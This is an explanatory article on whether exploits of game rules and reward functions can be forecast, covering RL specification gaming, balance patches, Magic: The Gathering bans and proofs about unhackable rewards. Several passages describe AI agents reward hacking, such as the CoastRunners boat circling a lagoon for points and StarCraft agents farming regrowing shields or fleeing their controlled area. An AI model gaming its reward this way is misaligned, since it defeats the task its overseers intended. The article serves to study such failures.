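# Can exploits of designed rules be forecast? Evidence from game balance patches and automated playtesting

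## Exploits, patches and what counts as a forecast

CoastRunners is a video game in which players race motorboats around a course. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI used it in experiments with reinforcement learning (RL), a method of training a program by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a program with a high score would also race well. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the program steered its boat into an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the program still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

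That circling is an exploit, a way of winning or scoring that the rules allow but their designer did not want. The points for targets were the specification, meaning the written rules, scoring or reward that stand in for what the designer wants. An optimizer is anything that searches for high scores under a specification, and here it was the training algorithm. Training produces a policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that the trained program, or agent, uses to choose its actions. Reward hacking is earning high reward in training without doing the intended task. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute such behaviour to the specification, not the learning algorithm. They expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, because a strong optimizer may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss.

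Players, as a group, also act as an optimizer. The metagame is the set of strategies they currently favour and how often they use each. Designers who dislike the metagame can issue a patch, a change to the rules or numbers of a game after release. *Off The Beaten Lane* (Cook, Summerville and Colton, 2017) describes patches to Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. Its developers buff (strengthen) the characters, items and spells that few players use, and nerf (weaken) those that are overused or too powerful. A ban goes further and removes a card or character from permitted play, either for one match, as when Dota 2 captains ban characters before play starts, or until further notice, as with the Magic: The Gathering card Nadu in 2024. In *What Should Be Banned?*, David Sirlin, a game designer and former tournament player, argues that bans suit discrete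 things such as cards, which a player either uses or doesn't, whereas players can get around a rule against "camping" (hanging back) for three minutes by camping for two minutes and 59 seconds.

Designers would rather find these problems before release by playtesting, which means playing the game themselves or having other people or programs play it.

### Bugs, and rules that work as written

Some exploits come from rules that work exactly as written, and others come from programming errors. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from research on the strategy game StarCraft II, collected from the researchers involved. The agents fought small battles, and one version of the reward function rewarded them for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One of the game's races has shields that grow back, and the agents learned to leave those enemies alive,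 wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. No part of the software malfunctioned. In another experiment, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the research software controlled them. StarCraft's fairly competent built-in computer player then took control and fought for them. The researchers fixed this by changing how the software handled the area's boundary.

Dharna and colleagues classify one case as a flawed objective and the other as a flawed environment. They concede that the classification depends partly on how the problem is fixed. If the researchers had penalised agents for leaving the area, the same behaviour would have counted as a case of a flawed objective.

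Commercial games contain many exploits of the rules as written. Soren Johnson, a designer on the Civilization series of strategy games, gives several examples in Game Developer's *Water Finds a Crack* (2011). In Civilization 3, chopping down a forest gave the nearest city ten units of production, and players could later replant forests. The best strategy was therefore to plant and chop forests repeatedly on every tile of the empire, which was very tedious. Another exploit came from the rule that a city works one map tile per citizen plus its home tile, which needs no citizen. A hundred citizens in five cities of twenty work 105 tiles, while the same hundred in fifty cities of two work 150, so players covered the map with tiny cities.

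The as-written exploit is the harder case because a tester has nothing to compare it with, whereas a crash is a fault whatever the designer intended. Mukai, Kato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Does Balance Break?* that conventional software testers can often state the correct output before they run the program. Balance testers can choose an acceptable range of win rates, but they must run many matches to learn the win rate of a given setting, because results vary. Truelove, de Almeida and Ahmed (2021) note in *We'll Fix It in Post* that games seldom have strict functional requirements, and the main requirement is usually to be fun.

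Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, ran into the same difficulty at the games company Electronic Arts (EA), where they trained agents to score against the computer goalie in an ice hockey game. They write that exploits are "hard to define before first seeing them". Some of their agents scored without taking a shot, which the team had not allowed for in its recording software. The method also could not distinguish exploits from ways of scoring that the designers intended, so a person had to check.

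People can examine the same trick and disagree about whether it is an exploit. Early players of Dota found that they could kill their own side's creatures to keep the other team from earning gold. Cook and colleagues recount that the developers of Dota 2 kept this trick, called "denying", and now teach it in tutorials, while the rival game League of Legends removed it. Backus (2025), in *Investigating the Prominence and Severity of Bugs and Glitches Within Games*, retells a study of two glitches that gave players for free what EA was selling as paid upgrades. EA called one a cheat and the other a feature. The one it tolerated still took players time, so the instant paid upgrade kept some of its appeal. Krakovna and colleagues state that there is no objective way to distinguish an undesirable loophole from a clever solution. Anyone who forecasts an as-written exploit is therefore predicting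 both what the optimizer will find and whether the designer will object to it.

### Four things a forecast can name

Forecasts of exploits differ a great deal in how much they commit to. In rising order of difficulty, a forecaster can name:

1. That some exploit exists. For CoastRunners: an agent can get a high score in this game without racing properly.
2. What kind it is. The agent will collect points that reappear instead of moving along the course.
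3. Which one it is. The agent will circle in the lagoon and hit those three targets.
4. When it will take over. By a stated point in training, most of the agent's runs will end in the lagoon.

Someone who predicts an exploit in every new game will seldom be wrong, but won't help the designer decide what to change. Johnson's team had a stock phrase for how reliably exploits turn up, "water finds a crack", and according to Dharna and colleagues, most experienced AI developers expect most reward functions to have exploitable loopholes.

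Naming the kind of exploit is useful because a designer can then check the rules for every source of points that refills. Naming the exploit itself lets the designer fix it before release. Johnson's team did this with the tiny cities, which had been a problem since the start of the series. Civilization 4 shipped with a maintenance cost per city that rose with the number of cities, and this ended the strategy. The forecast was right, but it relied on having watched players use the same exploit in earlier games. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) takes up the harder question of whether anyone can name an exploit that has not appeared before, in the case of language models and the automated judges that score them.

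The timing of an exploit depends on the optimizer as much as on the rules. Cook and colleagues describe how a patch to Dota 2 can take weeks to show its full effect. A better item makes one character stronger, more players pick that character, and a second character becomes valuable for beating the first. A forecast of timing also needs a threshold for when the exploit counts as having appeared. *SimHack* (2026) uses the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts show reward hacking. A forecast for a game would have to specify a share of matches.

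The order of difficulty holds only if the forecaster does not already know the exploit. Experimenters who study when reward hacking begins often plant the loophole themselves, so the forecaster knows the exploit in advance and only has to predict when it will be used. Predicting the timing correctly in such an experiment does not imply that the forecaster could find exploits.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

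A hit is an exploit that the forecaster named and the optimizer then used. A miss is an exploit that the optimizer used but the forecaster had not named. A false alarm is an exploit that the forecaster named but the optimizer did not use. In the fourth case, the forecaster judged something safe and the optimizer did not exploit it.

Suppose players find exploits in three cards from a new set of 250. A playtester who named ten suspects before release, including two of those three, has two hits, one miss and eight false alarms. A colleague who flagged all 250 has three hits, no misses and 247 false alarms. The colleague did better on hits alone, but the advice was worthless because flagging every card doesn't help designers decide which ones to change.

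False alarms are common in games. In *Playing to Win*, Sirlin responds to a player who claims to have an unbeatable tactic but politely avoids using it. Sirlin thinks it highly unlikely that the tactic is unbeatable, and suggests that the player has not learned the counter. He had often heard such claims about games that had plenty of tournaments and no dominant tactic.

Programs also produce false alarms because of sampling noise. Mukai and colleagues estimate a win rate as the number of wins divided by the number of simulated matches, and one of their examples treats 40 to 60 percent as balanced. A character whose true win rate is 57 percent will score above 60 percent in about one in four tests of 100 matches. With 2,500 matches per test, that happens roughly once in a thousand tests, but each test takes 25 times as much computation.

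A patch history on its own cannot score a forecaster, because it covers only exploits that players found and designers chose to fix. It rarely shows whether anyone at the studio had seen a given exploit coming, so even hits and misses are hard to tell apart. Four groups are absent altogether:

- Exploits that nobody has found. Cook and colleagues remark that discoveries in Dota 2 take a long time to surface despite hundreds of thousands of matches a day.
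- Exploits that the designer tolerates, such as denying, or knows about and has not managed to fix. Fuchs and colleagues mention that second sort, and they decline to reveal which of their agents' strategies count as exploits, so as not to help players.
- Suspicions that proved wrong. Designers have no reason to announce that a card they worried about was fine.
- Exploits removed before release, like the tiny cities in Civilization 4. These are the forecaster's best work, and they leave no patch behind.

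Designers patch to shake up a stale metagame as well as to fix exploits, so a nerf listed in patch notes does not prove that there was an exploit. Zhang and Keegan (2022), in *Characterizing disruptions in online gaming behavior following software patches*, counted 212 changes in a single Dota 2 patch, and it is unlikely that all of them fixed exploits.

Truelove and colleagues provide the largest count of fixes here. They labelled 12,122 bug fixes from 723 updates to 30 popular games, and "exploit", which they define as an unfair gain through behaviour the developers did not intend, was among the three rarest of their 20 categories. The count may understate how common exploits are, because it depends heavily on how the fixes were collected. The researchers picked out lines of the update notes that contained words such as "fix" or "corrected", and a nerf that simply lowers a number need not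 contain any of them. They also found that the news channel on Steam, the online store from which they chose the games, was missing some updates, especially small urgent ones, and that some bugs came back after a supposed fix. The developers they surveyed (47 replies) ranked exploits among the three types of bug most likely to do severe harm to a game, yet in the update notes exploits were the type least likely to appear in an urgent update. Truelove and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy.

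To score a forecaster properly, one needs a dated list of predictions from before release that includes the elements the forecaster thought safe.

### Players and training algorithms as optimizers

Players and RL training both optimize for the score under the rules as written. Sirlin argues in *How Far Should You Go to Win?* that any move that is legal in a tournament is part of the game, and that a player who uses it is never at fault. Players exploit rules even without an opponent. Johnson writes that many players of the role-playing game Morrowind ran into a wall for hours because it raised their character's Athletics skill. Dharna and colleagues report that agents behaved similarly in a 2021 contest built on the dungeon game NetHack. Many of the high scorers stayed in the early levels killing monsters over and over, because the score rewarded kills and the real goal was much deeper in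 the dungeon.

Players, however, talk to and copy each other. When Zhang and Keegan surveyed 449 Dota 2 players, 98.9 percent said they look for information on the day a patch comes out, and 89.5 percent said they change their choice of characters in response to the patch notes or gameplay. The respondents were recruited on social media and most had played for over a thousand hours, so the figures are probably higher than they would be for players in general. Still, one player's discovery can spread to the rest. Separate RL runs ordinarily share no information, and repeating them may add little. Fuchs and colleagues trained 20 agents independently with a standard method, and every one settled on one of the same two shots.

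Copying also makes popularity weaker evidence that a strategy is strong. Of the surveyed players, 44 percent said that after a patch they pick the character that feels strongest, compared with 14 percent in ordinary play, and the patch notes may influence which character feels strongest. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (2023) looks for similar habits in records of chess games, such as imitating famous grandmasters or favouring rare moves.

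Boredom also discourages players from using exploits, but less than one might hope. Johnson describes players who knew that the tiny-cities strategy was spoiling their game and often could not stop. The incentive is stronger in multiplayer games, where anyone who skips the tedious optimising falls behind. Tedium does not deter a training algorithm as long as the exploit keeps earning points.

The largest difference may be that people bring their own purposes to a game. OpenAI expected that the vast majority of humans would try to finish the CoastRunners course, so human playtesters could have raced for weeks without reporting the lagoon. In *Introducing...the Scrub*, Sirlin complains of players who hold themselves to rules that appear nowhere in the game. Some groups enforce such rules. According to research cited by Backus, certain tournaments for the shooter Counter-Strike relied on a "gentleman's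 agreement" not to use known bugs. Tampere University's *Greed Playing in LoL* summarises a case in which a League of Legends player was threatened with a permanent ban for repeatedly using an experimental strategy that broke with the community's norms. So an exploit can be missing from years of human play because of an agreement among players that doesn't bind an RL agent trained on the same rules.

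## What theory says about finding exploits before release

Suppose a game-breaking strategy turns up in one of every 100,000 games, and a studio plays 10,000 test games before release. The chance that at least one test game contains the strategy is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 10 percent. If the public then plays 10 million games, the strategy should turn up about 100 times. The studio would need about 300,000 test games to have a 95 percent chance of the strategy turning up at least once, and someone would still have to notice it.

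The real gap can be larger. In GamesIndustry.biz's *Balancing Hearthstone*, Dean Ayala, a designer of the online card game Hearthstone, says that a team of world-class players spends 14 weeks tuning each expansion, and that the public plays 100 times more than the team did in the first 30 seconds after release. If that figure is taken literally, a strategy with a 10 percent chance of turning up during the team's tests should turn up about ten times in those 30 seconds.

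There are also too many combinations of cards to check. Adding 250 cards to a pool of 4,000 creates a million pairs of one new and one old card (250 × 4,000) and 31,125 pairs of two new cards (250 × 249 ÷ 2), about 1.03 million in all. A tester who checked one pair a minute would need more than eight working years, and there are about 2.1 billion new sets of three. Smaller games have the same problem. Fortune (2016) reported that a Hearthstone expansion would add 134 cards to more than 700, which makes over 100,000 new pairs, though new restrictions on older cards reduced the number in the main format.

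Both calculations assume that testers don't focus on likely exploits. The calculation for games assumes that testers play like the public, so the strategy is no more likely to appear in a test game than in any other. The calculation for pairs assumes that testers give every pair of cards equal attention, although most pairs do nothing interesting together.

Experts use experience to narrow the search. Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Magic: The Gathering, describes "theory crafting", in which designers discuss what they expect from new cards based on years of experience, though it adds that nothing can replace playing. UVS Games' *Designing UniVersus* explains that the designers of that card game give every card some play but concentrate on the rarest cards and the characters, because those are most likely to define a format. If experience leads testers to try the dangerous strategy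 once in 1,000 games instead of once in 100,000, 10,000 test games should contain it about ten times, and the chance of missing it altogether falls from 90 percent to about one in 22,000.

That gain depends on testers suspecting the right cards. If they concentrate on rare cards, they play fewer games with common ones and become less likely to find an exploit that uses common cards. After release, players copy strong strategies, so the estimate of 100 appearances in 10 million games is probably too low.

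### Estimating what testers have missed

Testers can use what they have found to estimate how much they have missed, much as ecologists estimate how many species they have yet to see. *STADS* (2018) applies the ecologists' method to fuzzers, programs that automatically generate test inputs to see whether software misbehaves, and treats each distinct behaviour of the software as a species. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour is the number of behaviours seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs so far. If 10,000 test games produced 50 strategies that appeared only once, the chance of a new strategy in the next game would be about 0.5 percent. If no test has exposed an error, the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next test will expose one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) shows how to extrapolate the estimate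 to a longer run of tests.

But the estimate assumes that the search continues in the same way, and players who hear of a promising trick and refine it search differently. The estimate also requires someone to decide what counts as a distinct strategy.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the same gap for language models, which developers test on hundreds or thousands of queries before the public sends billions. They measured each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, even if it had not produced one. They took the ten highest probabilities, rescaled them so that they lay roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extended the line. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

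A developer could use such a forecast to decide whether a release was safe, even with a margin as wide as a factor of ten. The method needs test queries that resemble those in public use. The researchers also chose the harmful behaviours in advance, so the method can forecast how often a known failure will occur but can't identify unknown ones.

### The best response to a set of rules

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given way of playing. If someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to always play paper, which wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of a quarter of a point per game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines the exploitability of a policy as its performance against its worst-case opponent, which in this example is the player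 who always chooses paper. *ApproxED* (2023) describes it as how much players can gain by changing their own strategy while everyone else's stays the same. When nobody can gain this way, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, which in ordinary rock-paper-scissors means playing each option a third of the time.

Exploitability is a property of a strategy, and an exploit is a way of using the rules, but computing a best response would find both. In CoastRunners, the best response to the rules is the sequence of steering that earns the most points. A designer who could compute it before release would find the lagoon exploit, or one that scores even higher, without training an agent or hiring a tester. This computation is the exact form of the forecasting problem, because its result is the exploit itself. The optimizer that later plays the game might still not find that exploit. In a game with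 opponents, the best response depends on what they play, so the designer would have to repeat the computation for every metagame that might form.

Computing an exact best response requires searching the whole game tree (every possible sequence of moves), which is infeasible in large games, so Timbers and colleagues used search and reinforcement learning to approximate one. In small games their measure converged to the exact exploitability, and in large games the method learned to exploit even an agent from AlphaZero (a strong program for board games such as chess and Go). Any winning strategy that approximate search finds is real, but one may still exist if the search finds nothing.

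### Magic as a computer

For Magic, the exact computation is impossible even in principle. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019), in *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete*, proved that a game of Magic can carry out any computation that a computer can. They built a Turing machine, a simple model computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, out of cards:

- Each square of the tape is a creature. Its type (Elf, Rhino and so on) stands for the symbol, and its size records how far it is from the square that the machine is reading.
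- The program consists mostly of copies of Rotlung Reanimator, a card that creates a new creature whenever one of a certain type dies. Other cards let the players edit which types its text names.
- At each step the rules force one player, Alice, to cast a spell that kills the creature at the reading position. A Reanimator replaces it with the next symbol, and further forced spells resize the other creatures, which moves the tape along.

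Alice wins if the computation stops, and the game is a draw if it runs forever. The halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. So no procedure can decide the winner of every Magic position, even when neither player has any choices left.

So no program can correctly report, for every Magic position, whether a player is bound to win. But a program can still give the right answer for many positions, including simple ones that come up in ordinary play. It can also simulate a fixed number of turns, provided that the next position is always computable from the current one. Churchill and colleagues believe this is true of Magic, which has more than 20,000 cards, but have not proved it. An exploit that ruins tournaments has to win within the length of a match, so a simulation of limited length can reveal it.

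Churchill and colleagues list a 60-card deck, legal in Magic's Legacy tournament format, that can set up the machine on the first turn with the right draw, although they concede that rules against slow play might interfere. *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020) extends the machine so that a player's choices feed into its calculation. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) reports the same kind of result for the League of Legends card game and cites one by Adrian de Wynter for Civilization.

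Test teams would be in much the same situation without these proofs. Chess is finite, so a computer could in principle work out perfect play, but nobody has managed it because there are too many positions. Card game testers are likewise limited by the number of games they can play.

### A patch that makes rock more popular

A patch creates a new set of rules, so designers have to forecast again. Even in a tiny game the effect can be the opposite of what they intended. Suppose that the designer of rock-paper-scissors wants to see less rock and halves the value of its win over scissors, from one point to half a point. The other wins stay at one point, and the loser always loses what the winner gains. If players choose rock, paper and scissors with frequencies r, p and s, the average payoffs are:

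- rock: s/2 − p
- paper: r − s
- scissors: p − r/2

At equilibrium all three moves must have the same expected payoff, or players would switch, and in this game that payoff is zero. That gives r = s and p = r/2. Since the frequencies add up to one, rock and scissors each rise from 33 to 40 percent of play, and paper, which the designer did not change, falls to 20 percent. A naive baseline forecast, which assumes that only the altered element changes, would have predicted less rock.

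This happens because scissors now loses less when it meets rock, so there is more scissors and less paper, and paper is what beats rock. Zhou (2016), in *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, gives the same formula for three species that prey on each other in a cycle. Each species' share is proportional to how strongly one of the other two beats the other. Ecologists call this "survival of the weakest", and *Environment driven oscillation in an off-lattice May–Leonard model* describes it as the species with the lowest invasion rate ending up with the largest share of the population.

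Just after the patch, when each option still has a one-third share, rock loses a sixth of a point per game on average and scissors gains a sixth, so players initially drop rock. Rock recovers only after scissors has reduced paper's share enough. In Zhou's equations, the shares then circle the equilibrium indefinitely. A designer who checked the figures soon after the patch could see rock falling and conclude that the change had worked.

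Zhou describes similar behavior in an experiment where 360 students played the symmetric game in groups of six for 300 rounds. Among the 72 who played under one payoff setting, average choices were close to the equilibrium of a third each (36 percent rock). But the groups drifted from rock to paper to scissors and back, completing a cycle about every 35 rounds, so the equilibrium was a poor guide to any particular round.

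Hernandez, Gbadamosi and colleagues write in *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games* (2020) that designers can only guess at such effects from experience and intuition. Their tool searches for game settings that produce the match-up results a designer asks for. In one test, a version of rock-paper-scissors with a weaker rock, it found suitable payoffs within 160 attempts. But a table of match-ups doesn't show how often people will choose each option, and if a designer used the tool to halve rock's win, players would still choose rock more often than before.

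The reversal does not occur in every model. Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin (2020), in *Performance of weak species in the simplest generalization of the rock-paper-scissors model*, simulated four species on a grid. When they weakened one, its prey was the most abundant species, and weak species did no better or worse overall than strong ones. They conjecture that the same holds for more than four species. So theory offers no simple rule for predicting which way a nerf will push a game with dozens of characters. Measuring how far real patches shift the unpatched characters requires patch histories.

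### Rewards that cannot be hacked

Designers would not need to forecast exploits if they could write a specification that had none. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible in RL. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the training algorithm tries to increase. Write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns, with later rewards counting for less. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

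J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is unhackable, but Skalse and colleagues call it trivial, and an agent can learn nothing from it. An equivalent proxy, which ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, is also unhackable. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other proxies are.

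Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on it than cleaning the other two rooms, but is worth one point less to the owner.

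Even the proxy for two rooms fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, averages half a point on both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns zero on the proxy and one point on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The main theorem generalises this failure. If a set of policies contains an open set (roughly, a policy and every slight adjustment of its action probabilities), then two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on that set only if they are equivalent. RL algorithms commonly learn by adjusting action probabilities a little at a time, so the open-set condition is commonly met. The theorem also assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

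The reason is geometric. A policy's value is the sum, over every state and action, of the reward there multiplied by how often the policy visits it (later visits count for less). These visit frequencies make each policy a point in space, and each reward is a slope across that space. If two rewards slope in different directions, then from any point surrounded by other policies, some small step raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other. No such step exists if the rewards slope the same way or one of them is flat. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't rule out such steps, because that set also contains points surrounded by other policies in the set.

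Skalse and colleagues also proved that for any finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. The guaranteed proxy may not be very useful, since it may differ from the true reward only by treating two policies as equal that the true reward distinguishes.

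The same paper extends the main theorem to simulators. If a simulator and the real environment rank policies differently at all, and neither rates all policies equally, then any policy set that contains an open set includes a pair that they rank in opposite orders. Unlike in the earlier result, limiting the policies to a finite list does not guarantee that such reversals can be avoided. This matters for playtesting with bots because simulated opponents are imperfect copies of human players.

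The paper does bound how much the simulator and reality can disagree about which of two policies is better. If rewards are between zero and one per step, and the simulator's probabilities for a single step are off by at most δ, the disagreement is at most about δ times the square of the planning horizon (roughly, how many steps ahead the agent looks). An error of 0.001 allows a disagreement of at most 0.1 points over ten steps, but up to 10 points over a hundred.

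*Correlated Proxies* (2024) loosens the definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the strict definition but proves unhackability only for a set of two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward.

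### From possible exploits to likely ones

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to hacking in five. The definition would probably class all nine as hackable, so it can't distinguish those five from the other four.

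Skalse and colleagues suggest weighting hackability by the probability that training will encounter the policies involved. The 2026 experiments with language models measure a similar quantity, exposure, which is how often a policy produces a loophole pattern multiplied by how often the judge rewards that pattern.

A forecast can be useful even though exhaustive search fails for a large game. If three cards in a set of 250 contain exploits, flagging ten cards at random will catch an average of 0.12 of them. The proofs about Magic and about proxy rewards concern what is possible in the worst case, and neither limits how far an experienced designer or a program can improve on that average.

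## Case reports of exploits that reached players

Experienced designers still miss exploits, and a few have explained publicly how it happened. The fullest accounts are about Magic: The Gathering, whose publisher explains its card bans and sometimes describes how a banned card got through testing.

A game of Magic usually has two players. Each draws cards from a deck built beforehand and plays them by spending mana, which comes mainly from land cards. Among the tournament formats, Standard allows only recent sets, Modern allows sets from 2003 onward, and Legacy and Vintage allow almost every card. Commander is a casual format, usually for four players, and more people play it in person than any other format.

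### How Magic's designers test a set

Designing a set takes about two and a half years, according to Wizards of the Coast, and the designers playtest throughout. In the first few months they test only whether a new mechanic is worth keeping, using small decks filled out with simple existing cards. In the next stage they assign each tester particular card colours. When testers chose for themselves, too many took black and red, which tended to have the most cards for killing creatures, and the other colours got too little play. Later teams play about once a week and begin to adjust card costs.

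A group called Competitive Play Design does most of the searching for tournament exploits. Its members run the Future Future League, in which they build and play Standard decks about a year ahead of the public. An earlier league ran six months ahead, but its findings came too late to act on. The group concentrates on Standard and on drafts (games with decks built from newly opened packs), and only "keeps an eye on" the other competitive formats. A second group tests Commander. The set's designers mostly leave the cards unchanged while the two groups play, then make changes in response, and some of those changes get further testing. Production and distribution take another six months.

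Cards that matter mainly in older formats get less testing than Standard cards, and a card that changes at the very end may go to print untested in its final form.

In *The Nadu Situation* (2024), Magic's head designer defends late changes on the grounds that there is always a last day for changes, and moving it earlier only leaves less time to test and revise. The designer writes that the vast majority of late changes make the game better, which may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. The designer also argues that if a set were simple enough for its testers to solve, players would solve it within a minute of release. If so, a studio that wants a deep game has to accept that it will miss some exploits.

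### Oko, Thief of Crowns

Oko appeared in October 2019 in the set Throne of Eldraine. It is a planeswalker, a type of card that stays in play and lets its owner use one ability each turn until opponents destroy it, usually by attacking it. Playing Oko took only three mana, and each turn it could change any creature or artifact into an Elk with no abilities, even a powerful creature that an opponent had just spent six or seven mana to play.

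At a top-level tournament that November, nearly 70 percent of players had Oko in their decks, according to Hipsters of the Coast's *Banned in Standard Oko Thief of Crowns Once Upon a Time* (2019). The publisher, Wizards of the Coast, banned it from Standard on 18 November (*November 18, 2019, Banned and Restricted Announcement*, 2019). Star City Games' *Oko, Thief of Crowns, Nexus of Fate Banned In Pioneer* reports that Oko was later also banned in Pioneer, a format with a larger pool of cards, where the main Oko deck was winning nearly 60 percent of its online matches against other decks.

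In *Play Design Lessons Learned*, Bryan Hawley, the head of the Play Design team, writes that most of the strength of earlier versions of Oko lay in a broader ability to steal the opponent's cards, which was even less fun to play against than the Elks. He says the team made a series of late redesigns while also restructuring the deck that Oko belonged to and changing the mana costs of other planeswalkers, and it lost track of how strong the card had become. In particular, it underrated Oko's defensive ability to neutralise almost any card that mattered.

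Over the previous year, the team had deliberately raised the strength of Standard and returned to types of card it had been avoiding, including planeswalkers with low mana costs. Hawley writes that the team had believed three-mana planeswalkers to be very risky, but they proved riskier still. It had counted on opponents attacking them, which works less reliably against a planeswalker that costs so little mana. Another three-mana planeswalker, Teferi, Time Raveler, also caused trouble by making most instants (spells that a player can normally cast on the opponent's turn) useless. The designers had anticipated the kind of exploit that Oko allowed and had the card itself to examine, but they misjudged its strength.

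### Nadu and Amped Raptor

Nadu, Winged Wisdom came out in June 2024 in Modern Horizons 3, a set that entered Modern without passing through Standard. The set's lead designer, writing for Wizards of the Coast, explains that the company tested it differently from a Standard set. A small group of outside contractors with no other duties worked on it with a few play designers. They played more intensively than a normal test team, but for fewer weeks.

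For almost all of that time, Nadu was a flying creature with two abilities. It let its owner cast creatures and other lasting cards when the rules normally forbid it, and it gave its owner a card whenever an opponent targeted something the owner controlled. The testers considered it useful but nothing special.

After the playtesting, various departments reviewed the set one last time. In one meeting people worried about what the first ability would do in Commander, and the lead designer removed it. The card then had no obvious audience, so the designer rewrote the rest to give Commander players something to build a deck around. In the printed version, each of the player's creatures could give the player a card up to twice a turn when a spell or ability targeted it, including the player's own.

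Modern contains an old piece of equipment called Shuko, which a player can move from creature to creature for no mana, targeting a creature each time. With Nadu in play, each creature therefore gave the player two free cards a turn, and any lands among them went directly into play. The lead designer missed this, as did the last people in-house to see the card, and nobody playtested the final text.

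When the company previewed the card before release, players immediately worked out from the text alone that Shuko, or a creature with a similar free ability, could let someone draw an entire deck. Neither they nor the company yet knew how strong this exploit was. Early decks built around it were clumsy, and many relied on Thassa's Oracle, which wins the game for a player whose deck is empty but does little before then.

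Professional players then prepared for the Pro Tour, a top Magic tournament held two weeks after release. They removed the Oracle and found a complicated loop of other cards that produced effectively unlimited mana and could beat almost any defence. Nadu decks won 59 percent of their matches, and one won the tournament. Their turns also took so long that they disrupted the event. Nadu decks did worse afterwards, partly because the loop takes too long for the timer in online play, so many players went back to the Oracle. A studio that had tested Nadu with ordinary players, or online, would have underestimated it.

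*The Nadu Situation* attributes the failure to a missed interaction with free abilities, which the company already considered broken and had stopped making. A search of Modern's cards for free abilities that target a creature would have found Shuko, but someone would have had to think of running it for the new text.

The lead designer draws a different lesson, and now thinks that not fully understanding what the new text could do should have been reason enough to use something more familiar. The designer was aware of that gap before release, though not of Shuko. But treating such gaps as a warning sign would produce many false alarms, because the same account describes many other cards in the set as open-ended, and the testers never worked out how to make the best use of most of them.

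By contrast, the testers caught a problem with Amped Raptor, from the same set. An early version worked much like cascade, an ability that triggers when a player casts a spell. The player reveals cards from the deck until one with a lower mana cost appears, then casts it for free. The testers used the Raptor to cast Glimpse of Tomorrow, which shuffles everything its owner has in play into the deck and deals out random replacements. The resulting deck wasn't too strong, but its turns "took forever" and nobody enjoyed them. The deck still worked after several changes to the Raptor, so the designers eventually had to redesign the card.

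The early Raptor would have passed a balance test that looked only at win rates. People noticed the problem because they had to sit through it, and they would probably have noticed Nadu's long turns too. The lead designer believes the outcome would have been better if the contractors had seen the final Nadu while they were still testing. Two cards are too little evidence to prove that, but the team did recognise that the Raptor deck wasted everyone's time when they had the chance to play it.

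### The bans of August 2026

On 10 August 2026 the company banned three cards from Standard, for reasons given in Klomparens and Klomparens (2026). None of the three was a surprise by then. Badgermole Cub, for example, is a two-mana creature that gives its owner a rapidly growing supply of mana unless the opponent deals with it immediately. It had defined Standard since its release the previous November, and the company had discussed it in several earlier announcements without banning it.

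By August, players had built a new deck around it, Selesnya Offense, which also used a card from a later set. On MTG Arena, an online version of Magic, the deck was winning more than 57 percent of its matches and was the second most played in the format. A deck's win rate normally falls as it spreads, because opponents prepare for it, so a high win rate in a widely played deck is a bad sign. There was little evidence from in-person tournaments, since competitive players had spent the previous two months on Modern, another format. The company decided not to wait for tournament results from the coming season.

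The other two Standard bans rested even more on a forecast. Stormchaser's Talent and Gran-Gran each cost one mana and were central to the other two leading decks, one in each. Weakening one strategy changes the value of the others, so the designers banned both cards to keep either deck from taking over once the Cub was gone. Because all three cards were banned at once, nobody will find out whether that forecast was right.

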